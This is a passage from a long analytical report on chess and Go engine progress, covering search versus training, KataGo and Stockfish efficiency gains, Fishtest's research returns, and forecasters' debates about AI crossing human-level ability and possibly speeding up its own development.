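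According to Thompson and colleagues, the cost of the hardware used for chess peaked in 1996 and 1997, when Deep Blue played Kasparov, and then fell. They acknowledge that this weakens their case for cause and effect in chess after 1997, because developers no longer had to justify ever larger spending on computers. In Go, costs rose sharply in 2008, when MoGo's developers used supercomputers, and again when AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. From a crude count of processors, they estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. AlphaGo Zero, which came a year and a half later, was much stronger and ran on four chips.

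In both games, developers first beat the champion with unusually expensive machines, and programmers later reached the same level on cheaper ones. The date when engines overtook human champions therefore depended partly on spending. In chess, IBM brought it forward by several years by paying for special hardware.

### What search adds to a network

A neural network can choose a move without looking ahead, so researchers can measure how much strength search adds during play. Search added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's rating.

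Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, made the same comparison for chess and also trained a new network to imitate the results of Stockfish's search. They took 10 million games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 spend a twentieth of a second evaluating each legal move in every position. This produced 15 billion evaluations, which the network learned to predict. During play, it estimates the value of each legal move and picks the best, without examining any replies.

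| Program | Network's preferred move | Move with the best evaluation | With 400 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | – | 2299 | – |

*Ratings from a tournament between these programs and Stockfish. They aren't comparable with ratings on other lists.*

A search of 400 simulations added 478 points to AlphaZero and 440 to Leela, compared with choosing the move that led to the best evaluation. It added more compared with playing the move to which the network gave the highest probability. These gains are smaller than AlphaGo Zero's, which is unsurprising because the search was short and chess has draws.

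Better networks can also replace some search. Without search, Leela's network came within about 50 points of AlphaZero using 400 simulations. Ruoss and colleagues' network was 412 points weaker than the version of Stockfish it learned from, and they doubt that a larger network alone would close the gap.

Their network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. Ruoss and colleagues suggest several reasons for the gap. People resign lost games, while programs play on and the network sometimes fails to beat them. Programs may also punish its occasional tactical mistakes more reliably. And because people and programs rarely play each other, their ratings may not be comparable. The network also had a little help in won positions. When its five best moves all seemed more than 99% certain to win and Stockfish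 agreed, Stockfish chose among them.

Newer networks are more efficient. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a design from Leela's developers. Ruoss and colleagues report that it plays better than their own network at a similar size and with less computation. In one test position, the design's largest network found the only move that held a draw and recognised a fortress, an arrangement of pieces that the stronger side can't break through. Fortresses are hard for an engine that relies on search, because it may look many moves ahead without finding any sign that the stronger side is stuck.

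### Doubling the thinking time

Each doubling of search adds more rating points for a weak player than for a strong one. Hippke halved Stockfish 8's search 12 times and measured how much its rating fell at each step. The table averages the steps in groups of four because single steps are unreliable: the first few rest on only about 100 games each.

| Positions per move | Rating at the start | Rating at the end | Average change per halving |
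| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 17.5 million to 1.1 million | 3302 | 3205 | 24 |
| 1.1 million to 68,000 | 3205 | 2802 | 101 |
| 68,000 to 4,300 | 2802 | 1903 | 225 |

The decline is steep and continues well past human level. Draws probably explain much of the drop in the top row, so the decline may overstate how much less faster machines helped engines after they surpassed human champions. Hippke doesn't give the share of draws, but if, for example, the two versions drew 80% of their games in that row, leaving out the draws would turn 24 points into about 120, roughly the same as in the middle row.

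The point at which the gains shrink also depends on the engine. In a similar experiment with Houdini 3, from 2012, each doubling was still worth about 70 points at 4 million positions a move, while Stockfish 8's gains had already fallen below 70 points at about 1 million. Christiano wondered whether Stockfish was better suited to small amounts of computing. Hippke thought this was possible, because developers need thousands of games to test each change, so they play very fast games, often with 30 seconds per game.

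Go is a better test than chess, because draws don't hide the gains. Doubling the search added about 100 points to the rating of MoGo, which was far weaker than the best humans, and an estimated 150 to 250 to that of KataGo, which was already stronger than any human. Both figures may be too high, because they come mainly from games between closely related programs. Still, they don't suggest that extra search became less useful once Go engines surpassed human champions. A better network may even make extra search more useful, because the engine wastes less of it on bad moves.

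### How training trades against search

Computing used for training can produce equally regular gains. Jones (2021) studied this in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* using Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board. He chose Hex because its rules are simple and its board size is easy to change. Hex also has a program, MoHex, that plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so he could measure how far each engine was from perfect play.

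Jones used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He saved 2,800 versions during training and had every pair trained on the same board size play 1,024 games. On each board size, the best ratings stayed flat at the level of random play, then rose linearly with the logarithm of training computation, and levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, ten times the computation added about 500 rating points.

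Under the Elo formula, this means that an engine with twice its opponent's training leads by 150 points and should win about 70% of the games. Jones rounds this to two thirds and compares it with a game in which two players draw random numbers, one drawing twice as many as the other, and the highest number wins. The player with more draws wins exactly two thirds of the time, because each number is equally likely to be the highest. Ten times as many draws would give a lead of 400 rating points. Jones speculates that training might similarly give an engine a larger stock of strategies, but he says the resemblance could be a coincidence.

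*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that Neumann and Gros found similar straight lines for Connect Four and Pentago. In Go, AlphaGo Zero and KataGo gained roughly 200 to 350 points per doubling, more than the 150 in Hex, but the Go figures come from different rating pools and are based on doublings of training time rather than computation.

Jones trained all his networks without human games, and he found no jumps or plateaus along the straight part of the curve. He didn't measure how well people play on these boards, so his curves can't show what happens at human level. But they do show that each tenfold increase in training can bring the same gain until an engine comes close to perfect play. If chess and Go behave the same way, progress should slow near perfect play rather than at the level of the best human.

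Jones also measured how training and search can replace each other. On the 9×9 board, ten times as much training let an engine play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search. For example, an engine that needed 64 simulations a move needed only about four after ten times the training. This trade continued until the engine used no search at all. It is useful for anyone who plays many games, because training is done once while search is repeated on every move. It also makes the contributions of hardware and software harder to separate, because an engine that needs little search can seem to have better software when its strength may come from the computing used to train it.

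Jones had expected search during play to need much less compute than training for the same gain, and was surprised that one replaced the other so easily. He suggests the difference is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position that might arise.

### KataGo's fifty-fold saving

Programmers can also train a strong engine with less computation. ELF OpenGo used 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. KataGo's 19-day run in 2019 used about 27 processors of the same model, or 1.4 processor-years, and produced a slightly stronger engine. Wu ran three matches of 400 games between the two, and KataGo won all three by 69 to 96 rating points. The engines had equal numbers of simulations in one match and equal thinking time in the other two.

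Wu also compared the computation used to generate the training games, multiplying the number of times each program ran its network by a rough estimate of the computation per run. By this measure, which is less affected by differences in hardware, KataGo again used about a fiftieth of the computation. It used about a tenth as much as Leela Zero, although Leela Zero's final networks were twice as deep.

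To find out where the saving came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training with one improvement removed each time.

| Improvement | How it works | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed search lengths | searches thoroughly on only a quarter of moves and quickly on the rest, so that more games finish | 1.37 times |
| Forced exploration | makes the search try unlikely moves, then removes the failed tries from the training examples | 1.25 times |
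| Whole-board information | lets each part of the network use a summary of the entire board | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the reply | trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 times |
| Predicting territory and score | trains the network to predict who will own each point and by how much the game is won | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific additions | gives the network facts such as which stones an opponent can capture in a ladder | 1.55 times |

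Predicting territory is one way a better program can learn more from the same game. Suppose KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner. The result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, so the network needs many games to find it. If the network also has to predict who will own each point, its largest errors are in that corner, and training corrects them directly. Wu found that predicting ownership still helped at the end of the two-day runs, when the networks were about as strong as human professionals.

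The six savings multiply to a factor of about nine, well short of 50. Wu thinks nine is an underestimate, because several improvements were still becoming more useful when the short runs ended. He attributes some of the rest to differences in infrastructure and implementation. ELF's developers were also trying to reproduce AlphaZero's method, which DeepMind had run on thousands of chips with little need to save computation. Part of KataGo's saving was therefore probably easy to find once someone with fewer processors looked for it.

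Even so, four of the six improvements aren't specific to Go, and all of them came after Go engines had surpassed the best humans. Together, these four reduced the computing needed by a factor of about 3.6, but they may not work equally well in every game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) is modeled most closely on KataGo, but cautions that the best balance between finishing more games and searching more positions could be different in chess.

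KataGo's developers used the saving to train stronger networks. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that KataGo needed 513 processor-days to overtake ELF, while its later, stronger networks had used more than 15,000, about 29 times as much. KataGo's progress after 2019 therefore came from much more training computation as well as from better methods.

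## The research effort behind each gain

Chess engines gained roughly 50 rating points a year for decades, but each point could have taken more work over time. Stockfish is the easiest engine to check, because its developers publish almost everything they test. Their records suggest that later gains took more testing than earlier ones, although the main published estimate of the increase is probably too high. The records start in 2013, well after engines surpassed human champions, and no comparable records exist for earlier years.

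### How Fishtest judges a change

Stockfish's programmers test their ideas on Fishtest, the project's volunteer testing network. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes the standard procedure. A modified copy of the engine has to pass a test against the current version in games with ten seconds per engine, then another with one minute, plus a little extra time for each move. Other developers then review the code, and they can still reject a change that adds a lot of complexity for a small benefit.

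Each test lasts only as long as it needs to. One setting for the longer games compares two possibilities: that the change adds 0.25 rating points, and that it adds 1.75. Fishtest stops when the results are about 19 times as likely under one possibility as under the other, which keeps the risk of a wrong verdict near 5% in both cases. A change that really adds x points then passes with a probability of about

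1 / (1 + 19^((1 − x) / 0.75))

A worthless change passes about 2% of the time, a change worth one point passes half the time, and a change worth 1.75 points passes 95% of the time.

Simplifications have to pass an easier test, in which the two possibilities are a loss of 1.75 points and a gain of 0.25. One programmer wanted to remove a small term from the evaluation. The simpler version passed at both speeds, after 38,008 games at the fast one and 91,232 at the slower one, where it won 24,686, lost 24,547 and drew the rest.

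Fishtest scores games in pairs, which saves a lot of testing, according to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*. In the slower test above, pairing reduced the random variation by nearly two thirds, but the measured difference still had a margin of error of about one point. Testing the removal of that one term took 129,240 games in total, while the final Swedish rating list used 164,540 games from 39 years.

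### What the tests have cost

By November 2026, volunteers' computers had played over 10.3 billion games for Fishtest, using more than 20,900 years of processor time, or about one minute per game. Stockfish gained about 120 points in Fishtest's first twelve months, but later gains took far more testing. For version 15, released in April 2022, the developers tested nearly 13,000 changes and kept the best 200, and volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year, according to the Stockfish project. Version 15 was 36 points stronger than version 14, so each point took more than 20 million games.

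The 200 changes added an average of 0.18 points each, although a change normally needs to be worth about a point to have an even chance of passing. Some were presumably simplifications, which only have to avoid making the engine weaker. Others probably passed by luck, since programmers try thousands of ideas and even a small error rate lets some worthless ones through. Draws also shrink the total gain.

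The first year's results understate the effort needed to improve the strongest engines. In March 2013 Houdini 3 led Stockfish by 105 points on the CCRL list, so most of Stockfish's 120-point gain probably came from catching up with a stronger engine. Those points may have been easier to gain because rivals had already shown they were possible.

### An estimate of the returns

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, measured how Stockfish's progress depended on the amount of testing. They combined 255 measurements of its rating between 2013 and 2024 with the number of tests that Fishtest completed each day. They then fitted an equation that economists use for research in general:

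growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the engine's efficiency, meaning how little computing it needs to reach a given strength, and I is the number of tests per day. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the engine improves, λ measures how much extra testing speeds up progress, and θ is a constant. The ratio r = λ/β measures the returns to research.

| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error | Meaning |
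| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| λ | 0.392 | 0.079 | twice as many tests make efficiency grow 31% faster |
| β | 0.476 | 0.066 | once efficiency has doubled, the same testing makes it grow 28% more slowly |
| r | 0.825 | 0.15 | to keep the same pace after efficiency doubles, testing has to grow 2.3 times |

The last figure would be between about 2.0 and 2.8 if r were one standard error higher or lower.

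Dividing efficiency's growth rate of 55% a year by testing's 23% gives a much more optimistic estimate of r, about 2.4. But this is valid only if both have settled into steady growth, and the fitted equation suggests that they hadn't. With r at 0.825 and testing growing 23% a year, efficiency growth would eventually slow to 19% a year, and rating gains would fall from about 79 points a year to 27.

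Since then the pace has been in between. The Stockfish project's reported gains for versions 18 and 19 add up to at most 90 points in two years. In the Computer Chess Index (2026), Stockfish gained about 42 points a year from version 12 to version 18 in the fastest games and 25 in the slowest. These figures come from different tests and openings, so they are only a rough check on the prediction.

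### The 2020 jump and other difficulties

Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020 when it adopted NNUE. A model that assumes ordinary random variation can't easily produce such a jump, so Erdil and colleagues used one that allows occasional large jumps. Even then, jumps of that size were uncommon in simulations.

Erdil and colleagues checked the result by fitting the model to the first 80% of the data, deliberately including the jump, and predicting the rest. A version in which testing affected progress made the remaining data about 16 times as likely as a version in which it had no effect. Using the full data, they also rejected the hypothesis of no effect (p = 0.004). This is moderately good evidence that more testing went with faster progress, but it doesn't establish which caused which. Programmers may submit more tests when a new method gives them more ideas to try. Erdil and colleagues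 found no good way to correct for this and say that other reasonable models might overturn the result.

Fishtest's daily test totals also leave out much of the work, including the shogi research behind NNUE and the computing that Leela's volunteers contributed. A broader measure, such as the number of people working on game-playing programs, could have grown at a very different rate. Erdil and colleagues point out that narrow measures often grow faster in a new field because they start from almost nothing.

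### Turning rating points into speed

The estimate also depends on how Erdil and colleagues converted rating points into efficiency. They used

efficiency factor = exp(rating gain / 143)

The number 143 comes from the Stockfish developers' finding that a 1% increase in speed adds 1.43 points in one-minute games. A 44-point gain, such as version 19's, therefore equals running the old version about 1.36 times as fast. A 130-point gain, the press estimate for version 12, equals running it about 2.5 times as fast.

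The factors are larger when calculated from the history of chess hardware. Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, or 73 points per doubling, while the formula implies 99 points per doubling. The table compares the two conversions with a direct test that gave Stockfish 14 extra time against Stockfish 17.

| Rating gain | Speed by the formula | Speed by the historical trend | Extra time in a direct test |
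| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 44 | 1.36 times | 1.5 times | – |
| 130 | 2.5 times | 3.4 times | – |
| 164 (Stockfish 14 to 17) | 3.1 times | 4.8 times | about 16 times |

The historical trend covers six decades of programs, most of them much weaker than Stockfish, and combines the effects of faster machines and better programming. The formula comes from small speed changes to one engine, and *Useful data* recommends it only for speedups below about 5%. Larger increases in thinking time add fewer points per doubling. In the one-minute test, giving Stockfish 14 eight times as much thinking time reduced its deficit from 164 points to 46, or about 39 points per doubling.

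Newer versions also benefit less from extra time. In one set of very fast games, 20% more time added about 40 points to version 11 but only 25 to version 15. Using 143 for every version therefore understates efficiency gains after 2020, so Erdil and colleagues' value for r is probably too low. If so, testing would have to grow by a factor of less than 2.3 for each doubling of efficiency. The direct comparisons cover too few versions to show how much less.

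Even the at least sixfold saving that the Stockfish project advertises for analysing games with version 17 instead of version 14 is about twice what the formula gives.

### Small changes and new methods

Most of Fishtest's work goes into changes worth a point or less, but a new method can add as much as several releases of small changes. Two examples are NNUE and Chessformer, the network design that Leela's developers adopted. Chessformer is a transformer, a type of network that can use information from every part of its input when processing each part. In Chessformer, those parts are the 64 squares of the board.

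A standard transformer has to learn which squares matter to each other. Opposite corners are far apart, for example, but a bishop can move from one to the other in a single turn. Chessformer therefore adds an adjustment that reflects how pieces move and that changes with the position. In one case Monroe and colleagues illustrate, the adjustment points a white rook towards squares a rook's move away, while the ordinary part of the network picks out important pieces. Together they direct the rook's attention to a pinned black knight.

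To measure the gain in strength, Monroe and colleagues played two versions of Leela against each other, one with a Chessformer network of 191 million parameters and the other with an older network of 195 million. The older network, which Leela had used in tournaments, was convolutional, meaning that it mainly combined information from neighbouring squares. The games started in pairs from unbalanced openings taken from human play. Both sides had the same thinking time, which the testers adjusted to the speed of each graphics card. The table shows how many positions the older version examined per game.

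| Positions per game | Chessformer's wins | Losses | Draws | Rating gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about 160,000 | 846 | 223 | 931 | 112 ± 7 |
| about 320,000 | 806 | 186 | 1,008 | 111 ± 7 |
| about 640,000 | 779 | 190 | 1,031 | 105 ± 7 |

These games were fast, at roughly 8 to 32 seconds per engine on an average card. But the gain hardly shrank when thinking time quadrupled, so it probably isn't limited to very fast play.

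Monroe and colleagues compare this with a gain of about 46 points from 14 months of work on Stockfish, whose developers test over 10,000 ideas a year. This suggests that a better design can add more strength than a year of small improvements, although Leela and Stockfish started from different levels. The comparison doesn't show that the design took less work to find, because nobody has counted the failed designs that came before it.

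The amount of computing used for training is also hard to compare. Monroe and colleagues trained the network on games from an earlier Leela run, so they avoided generating new games, the part of the process that takes the most computing. Volunteers had supplied the computing for those games, and the earlier run already used a transformer with the same main features.

In a smaller experiment, Monroe and colleagues trained several networks of about four million parameters on the same data, changing only how each represented the relationships between squares. The version with Chessformer's adjustment was 83 points stronger than a standard transformer, and a smaller version matched the standard one with about 60% of the computation. The design, rather than the training games, therefore seems to account for much of the improvement.

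Small changes and new methods also depend on each other. Adopting NNUE gave Stockfish's developers new details to improve, and by version 15 the network was in its fourth generation. Stockfish has kept winning the main TCEC championship, despite Leela's tournament wins with Chessformer.

### Effort before engines surpassed humans

Chess before 2006 has no usable record of research effort to compare with the rating gains. Feng-hsiung Hsu began the project that became Deep Blue as a graduate student in 1985, and IBM later hired him and added a small team. Their three-author technical account describes a machine with 480 special chess chips but gives no total for salaries, chip design or computing. Even a reliable budget would be hard to compare with Stockfish's, because designing chips is very different work from testing small changes to a program.

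Commercial programmers mostly worked alone or in small groups and had good reason to keep their methods secret. Nobody has compiled their hours or the number of games they played to test each version. They also couldn't have tested changes the way Fishtest does. Even with games scored in pairs and as little random variation as in the slower Fishtest example, the margin of error after 1,000 games is about ten points. A programmer with one or two computers could rarely have identified a one-point improvement, so progress must have depended more on larger changes and personal judgment.

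Nobody can say whether a rating point in chess took more work after engines surpassed human champions than before. Erdil and colleagues' estimate covers only the later period. Extending it back to the 1980s would assume that research had the same returns when programmers had different tools, faced human players stronger than their engines and could expect large gains from each new computer.

### Money and labour in Go

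The change in effort is easier to see in Go than in chess, though still hard to measure. Before AlphaGo, individuals and small research groups wrote most of the leading programs. DeepMind brought a larger team and much more computing. Its 2016 paper on AlphaGo has 20 authors and the AlphaGo Zero paper has 17, while David Wu wrote the 2019 KataGo paper alone. But author lists leave out support staff and don't show how long each person worked.

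Training the original AlphaGo's three main networks took roughly 1,450 processor-days. KataGo had used 513 when it overtook ELF OpenGo, and KataGo's later networks took more than 15,000. We can't use these totals to calculate the effort per rating point, because the processors were different models and the totals leave out failed experiments. They also exclude AlphaGo's later versions, whose training games ran on Google's own chips.

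After engines surpassed humans, research effort seems to have risen in chess and fallen in Go. Stockfish's testing grew roughly tenfold between 2013 and 2024, while the computing devoted to Go fell sharply after DeepMind left. Yearly gains, which held fairly steady in chess but slowed in Go, are therefore a poor guide to how hard engines became to improve.

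## What forecasters have inferred about AI progress

Forecasters have used chess and Go to argue for opposite conclusions about AI. Some point to the decades engines took to go from beginner to champion level, and expect more general AI to pass through the human range slowly too. Others point to AlphaGo Zero, which did the same in days. A separate argument is that AI should slow down near human level because it learns from people. The games are fairly good evidence that progress doesn't have to slow at human level, but much weaker evidence of how fast AI will improve at work with no clear rules or winners.

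### Decades to cross the human range

In January 2015, before any program had beaten a Go professional without a handicap, Grace asked in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’* how long AI would take to get from ordinary human ability to Einstein's. Chess machines beat steadily better players for about four decades before they beat Kasparov. Progress in Go and poker looked similar, and backgammon took about two decades. Machine translation and self-driving cars also seemed to be improving gradually through the human range. The clearest exceptions were easy or narrow problems, such as arithmetic.

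In October 2020 AI Impacts published durations for chess, and Grace did the same for Go.

| Game | First program to human beginner | Beginner to past the best human | Further progress by October 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | about 0 years | about 49 years | 14 years |
| Go | 0 to 19 years | more than 30 years | 3 years |

*The chess page's summary gives 11 years of further progress, but its dates, 2006 to 2020, give 14.*

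The starting point for chess is uncertain because it comes from a chart that gives a 1957 machine a beginner's rating of about 800, apparently without a source. But an error of a few years would hardly change the total.

Human chess ratings range from about 800 to Carlsen's 2882. By July 2020 the top engine on the Swedish list was rated 3558, which is 676 points above Carlsen, or about a third of the human range. AI Impacts knew of no upper limit. Both pages stop in 2020, so their last column gives only a minimum for how long engines can keep improving beyond human level.

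These histories show that a machine can take decades to go from beginner to champion, but the time depends on the starting level. Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner level to AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, but only about five to get there from amateur 5 dan, which Zen reached in 2011. AlphaGo beat Lee five months after beating Fan Hui, a professional. Those five months are more relevant than the 30 years to how soon AI will overtake professionals after first matching one of them.

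A commenter on Grace's 2015 post pointed out that the gap between a beginner and a champion reflects years of practice as well as talent. Practice might account for most of that 2,000-point gap. If so, the decades engines took to cross it are weak evidence about the difference in general intelligence between an ordinary person and a genius.

Grace gave reasons why general AI might differ from board games. Progress in games might have come mostly from faster hardware, and progress in general AI from better algorithms or more training data. Human thinking might also gain more from extra computing than chess programs do. She estimated that chess programs gained 30 to 60 rating points from each doubling of hardware, but that doubling the size of a human brain would add about 300.

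The second figure, 300 points per doubling of brain size, is a very rough estimate. Brain size varies between people with a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about seven standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. The correlation between brain size and intelligence is about one third, so a doubling corresponds to about two standard deviations of intelligence. The estimate assumes that half of that carries over to chess, where a standard deviation is about 300 points. In later tests, Stockfish 8 with very little time to search and KataGo in Go both gained roughly 200 points per doubling, which narrows the gap between the estimates for brains and engines.

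### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued for years about whether one AI system could quickly grow more capable than the rest of the world combined, an outcome they called "foom". Yudkowsky thought it plausible and Hanson thought it very unlikely. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his view in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (MIRI, October 2017).

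Yudkowsky argued first that accumulated human knowledge mattered less than Hanson expected, since DeepMind got a stronger program by discarding all the Go theory people had developed over centuries. Second, a single laboratory had pulled far ahead of everyone else with a fairly simple design, although Hanson expected progress to depend on parts from many specialised companies. Third, Go programs went from having no real chance against professionals to being far better than them in about two years. Yudkowsky had expected the fastest gains to come from an AI that improved itself, but AlphaGo's developers achieved this pace without self-improving AI.

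He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, and that AlphaGo was not a general AI. But he noted that people had needed centuries to learn the game under the same rules.

Hanson replied that the debate was about abilities across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. Simple software tools had long been superhuman at tasks such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and AlphaGo Zero was one more. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and he expected broad AI to do the same. Another good tool was therefore little evidence that a few simple ones would be enough for broad AI. In an earlier exchange about AlphaGo on his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson had argued that large innovations are rare and that most value comes from many small ones.

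The later history of the two games partly supports each of them. The first AlphaGo was roughly 1,200 rating points ahead of older programs, a very big gain from one laboratory. But DeepMind published its methods, and within two years KataGo, mainly the work of one programmer, had used far less computing to overtake a replication of AlphaZero. In chess, Stockfish's developers made hundreds of tiny improvements, as Hanson would expect, along with an occasional big one such as NNUE.

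AlphaGo Zero's training time in days is also a poor measure of speed, because it depends on how many machines DeepMind used. The two years Yudkowsky cites are more informative, because they include the human work between versions. They show that a well-funded team can take one skill from below professional level to far above it very quickly, but they don't settle Hanson's question about breadth.

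### Why the human range might be wide

Yudkowsky had earlier argued that people misjudge differences in intelligence. They imagine large gaps between a mouse and a chimpanzee, a chimpanzee and an ordinary person, and an ordinary person and Einstein. He thought the last gap was tiny compared with the others, so an AI that took years to reach a chimpanzee's level might pass both the ordinary person and Einstein almost at once.

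The blogger Scott Alexander found this argument convincing until he saw Grace's data, and then looked for a way to reconcile the argument with them. Grace suggested that everyone carries harmful mutations, and that a brain with many slightly broken parts can work much worse than one with few, even though both have the same basic design. Alexander thought this might explain differences between people, but not why those differences should seem large compared with the gap between people and mice.

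A second explanation is that brains didn't evolve to play chess. He compared a beginner to a child with a powerful gaming computer who can run only Minecraft and has to build a calculator out of the game's blocks. The calculator would be slow even on a fast computer. A chess master may have found a way to use more of the brain's power. This would make the range of human skill wide in chess but narrow in tasks that brains handle naturally. Driving seemed to be a counterexample, because it draws on natural abilities, yet progress on self-driving cars had stalled at a level between the worst and best human drivers.

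Alexander's third idea was that an AI may be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, so its average stays within the human range for years. Chess fits this well. Around the time engines overtook the champions, people could still do well by steering for positions that machines misjudged. The Go engine KataGo later lost to an encirclement that amateurs can anticipate. Alexander still found it surprising that such uneven abilities so often average out near human level.

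Alexander's last suggestion was that the human range really is enormous. On an imaginary scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the least able person 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI that improved steadily would then spend most of its time within the human range. But evolution went from chimpanzee to human intelligence quickly, which might mean that intelligence is easy to increase once the basic design works. Alexander thought the idea explained the data well but was unsure whether to believe it.

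Evidence from chess and Go can't show which of these explanations is right, because animals such as mice have no ratings to compare with those of humans. It does weaken any forecast that relies on the human range being narrow in every skill.

### Would learning from people slow AI down?

Large language models learn first from human writing, and then from examples and exercises that experts prepare. While a model is worse than experts, developers can improve it by finding existing examples of better work. Once it matches the best experts, developers have to create better examples than any person has produced. If that takes more resources than finding existing ones, progress should slow.

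*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives perhaps the strongest recent version of this argument, although it concludes that the effect is limited. It describes a "human-quality ceiling", roughly the best training data that developers can get from experts or from things experts have built. Companies have been moving towards this ceiling, for example by paying former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. To go beyond it, an AI has to think for a long time to produce better work than any in its training data.

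Forethought expects the lack of better human examples to slow progress once, but not to stop it or prevent it from speeding up later. For example, three successive improvements that would have taken 12, 8 and 5 months with better human examples might each take 50% longer, or 18, 12 and 7½ months. Each would still take less time than the one before. This assumes that better data is about equally hard to create at every level above the human ceiling, which nobody has tested. Forethought adds that data in many fields is already close to that ceiling, so if progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

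A stronger claim is that learning from people could limit the ideas an AI can come up with. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss this as the "abstraction barrier" in *From AGI to ASI*. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with scientific content only from before Newton. They think it very unlikely that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without concepts such as calculus and electromagnetism.

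Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training on human data does not in principle limit an AI to human ability. They note that people record events they couldn't have predicted. A nurse only has to read a blood test result to record it, but a model that learns to predict the result has to understand something about the patient. Similarly, a game's recorded winner can help a network learn about a position that both players misjudged.

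The first step of the slowdown argument is that copying people stops helping. Evidence from chess supports this, because networks that only imitated Lichess players gained less from imitation as the players they copied got stronger. But no leading engine reached human level by imitation alone.

AlphaGo is the closest test of whether losing human examples hurts progress, because it began with human games but made its largest gain once it relied more on self-play. DeepMind improved the network and the training method at the same time, so those changes could have kept any harm from showing in the ratings.

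Genewein and colleagues suggest that a training cycle like AlphaZero's might help language models get past a shortage of human data. A model would use extra computing power to improve its answers, and developers would train the next model on those improved answers. The researchers think a data shortage might slow AI progress rather than stop it.

### Where the games are a poor guide

AlphaZero's training cycle worked because the rules of the game determined every result automatically and without error. Few jobs have such a reliable measure of success. A business plan may fail for reasons unrelated to its quality, and experts can disagree about a legal argument even after the case is decided. Genewein and colleagues call the lack of reliable tests for general ability above human level the "evaluation problem", and think it could stall an AI that tries to improve itself. If the test is wrong,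 extra training teaches the model to do well on the test without necessarily improving its general ability.

Self-play also let engines practise millions of times without consequences. According to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, self-driving cars also learned from repeated practice but took decades where AlphaZero took hours, because safety and practical limits slowed each round. Tom Reed, a former AI governance researcher, told Transformer that research has the same problem. Even if every employee of a chip factory wore a camera and narrated the work, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and then more delays.

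Forethought argues that a learning method transfers to new tasks much better than a network trained with it. The same method produced networks that mastered chess and Go, though a network trained only on chess can't play Go. An AI might therefore develop a better learning method on tasks inside a computer, then use it to learn physical or office work from a modest number of real examples. Chess and Go are weak evidence for this because both have exact rules and a clear winner. The transformer is better evidence because researchers developed it for text and then used it for images, sound and robot control.

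Other work may also offer less room for improvement beyond human level. In slides from 2025, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan distinguishes three limits on human ability. People are limited in chess by how much they can calculate, in medical research by existing knowledge, and in writing by the nature of the task. More computing directly removes only the first limit, and he believes most tasks aren't like chess.

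*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to an essay by Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, instead uses chess history as a parallel for how their argument may hold up over time. That history does include a warning, since Deep Blue beat Kasparov only seven years after Hans Berliner's team dismissed the idea that deeper search alone would soon produce a champion.

Chess and Go may have less room for improvement than some other fields because perfect play sets a limit in both games. The best Go engines may already be within about a stone of that limit. Mathematics has no comparable limit, so progress there could continue for much longer. A slowdown in chess ratings near perfect play would therefore be a poor reason to expect a slowdown in mathematics.

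The largest difference may be that no engine did its own research. AlphaZero produced better examples to learn from as it improved, but people designed its network and training method, and neither design changed during training. An AI that could design its successors might speed up its own development. The forecast in *Foom & Doom 1*, by the researcher Steven Byrnes, doesn't rely on this. Byrnes expects a future kind of AI, different from language models, to go from seemingly irrelevant to superintelligent with perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. AlphaZero is one of his comparisons, but a reader objected that it needed nothing from outside the game except the rules and the goal.

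Stockfish gives a rough idea of what might happen if an engine could do research. Suppose each doubling of its efficiency also doubled the research. With the exponents that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho estimated, the growth rate would change by a factor of

2^(0.392 − 0.476) = 0.94

so progress would slow by about 6% with each doubling. However, the estimate is uncertain enough that progress could also speed up, and it was probably too pessimistic in the first place. It also comes from one program whose skill at chess doesn't help anyone write a better chess program.

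Research might get harder in AI too. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. They add that a company whose researchers are capable AI systems could run 20 times as many copies of them within hours or weeks. Those copies would still have to wait for experiments to finish.

### Models that pass experts

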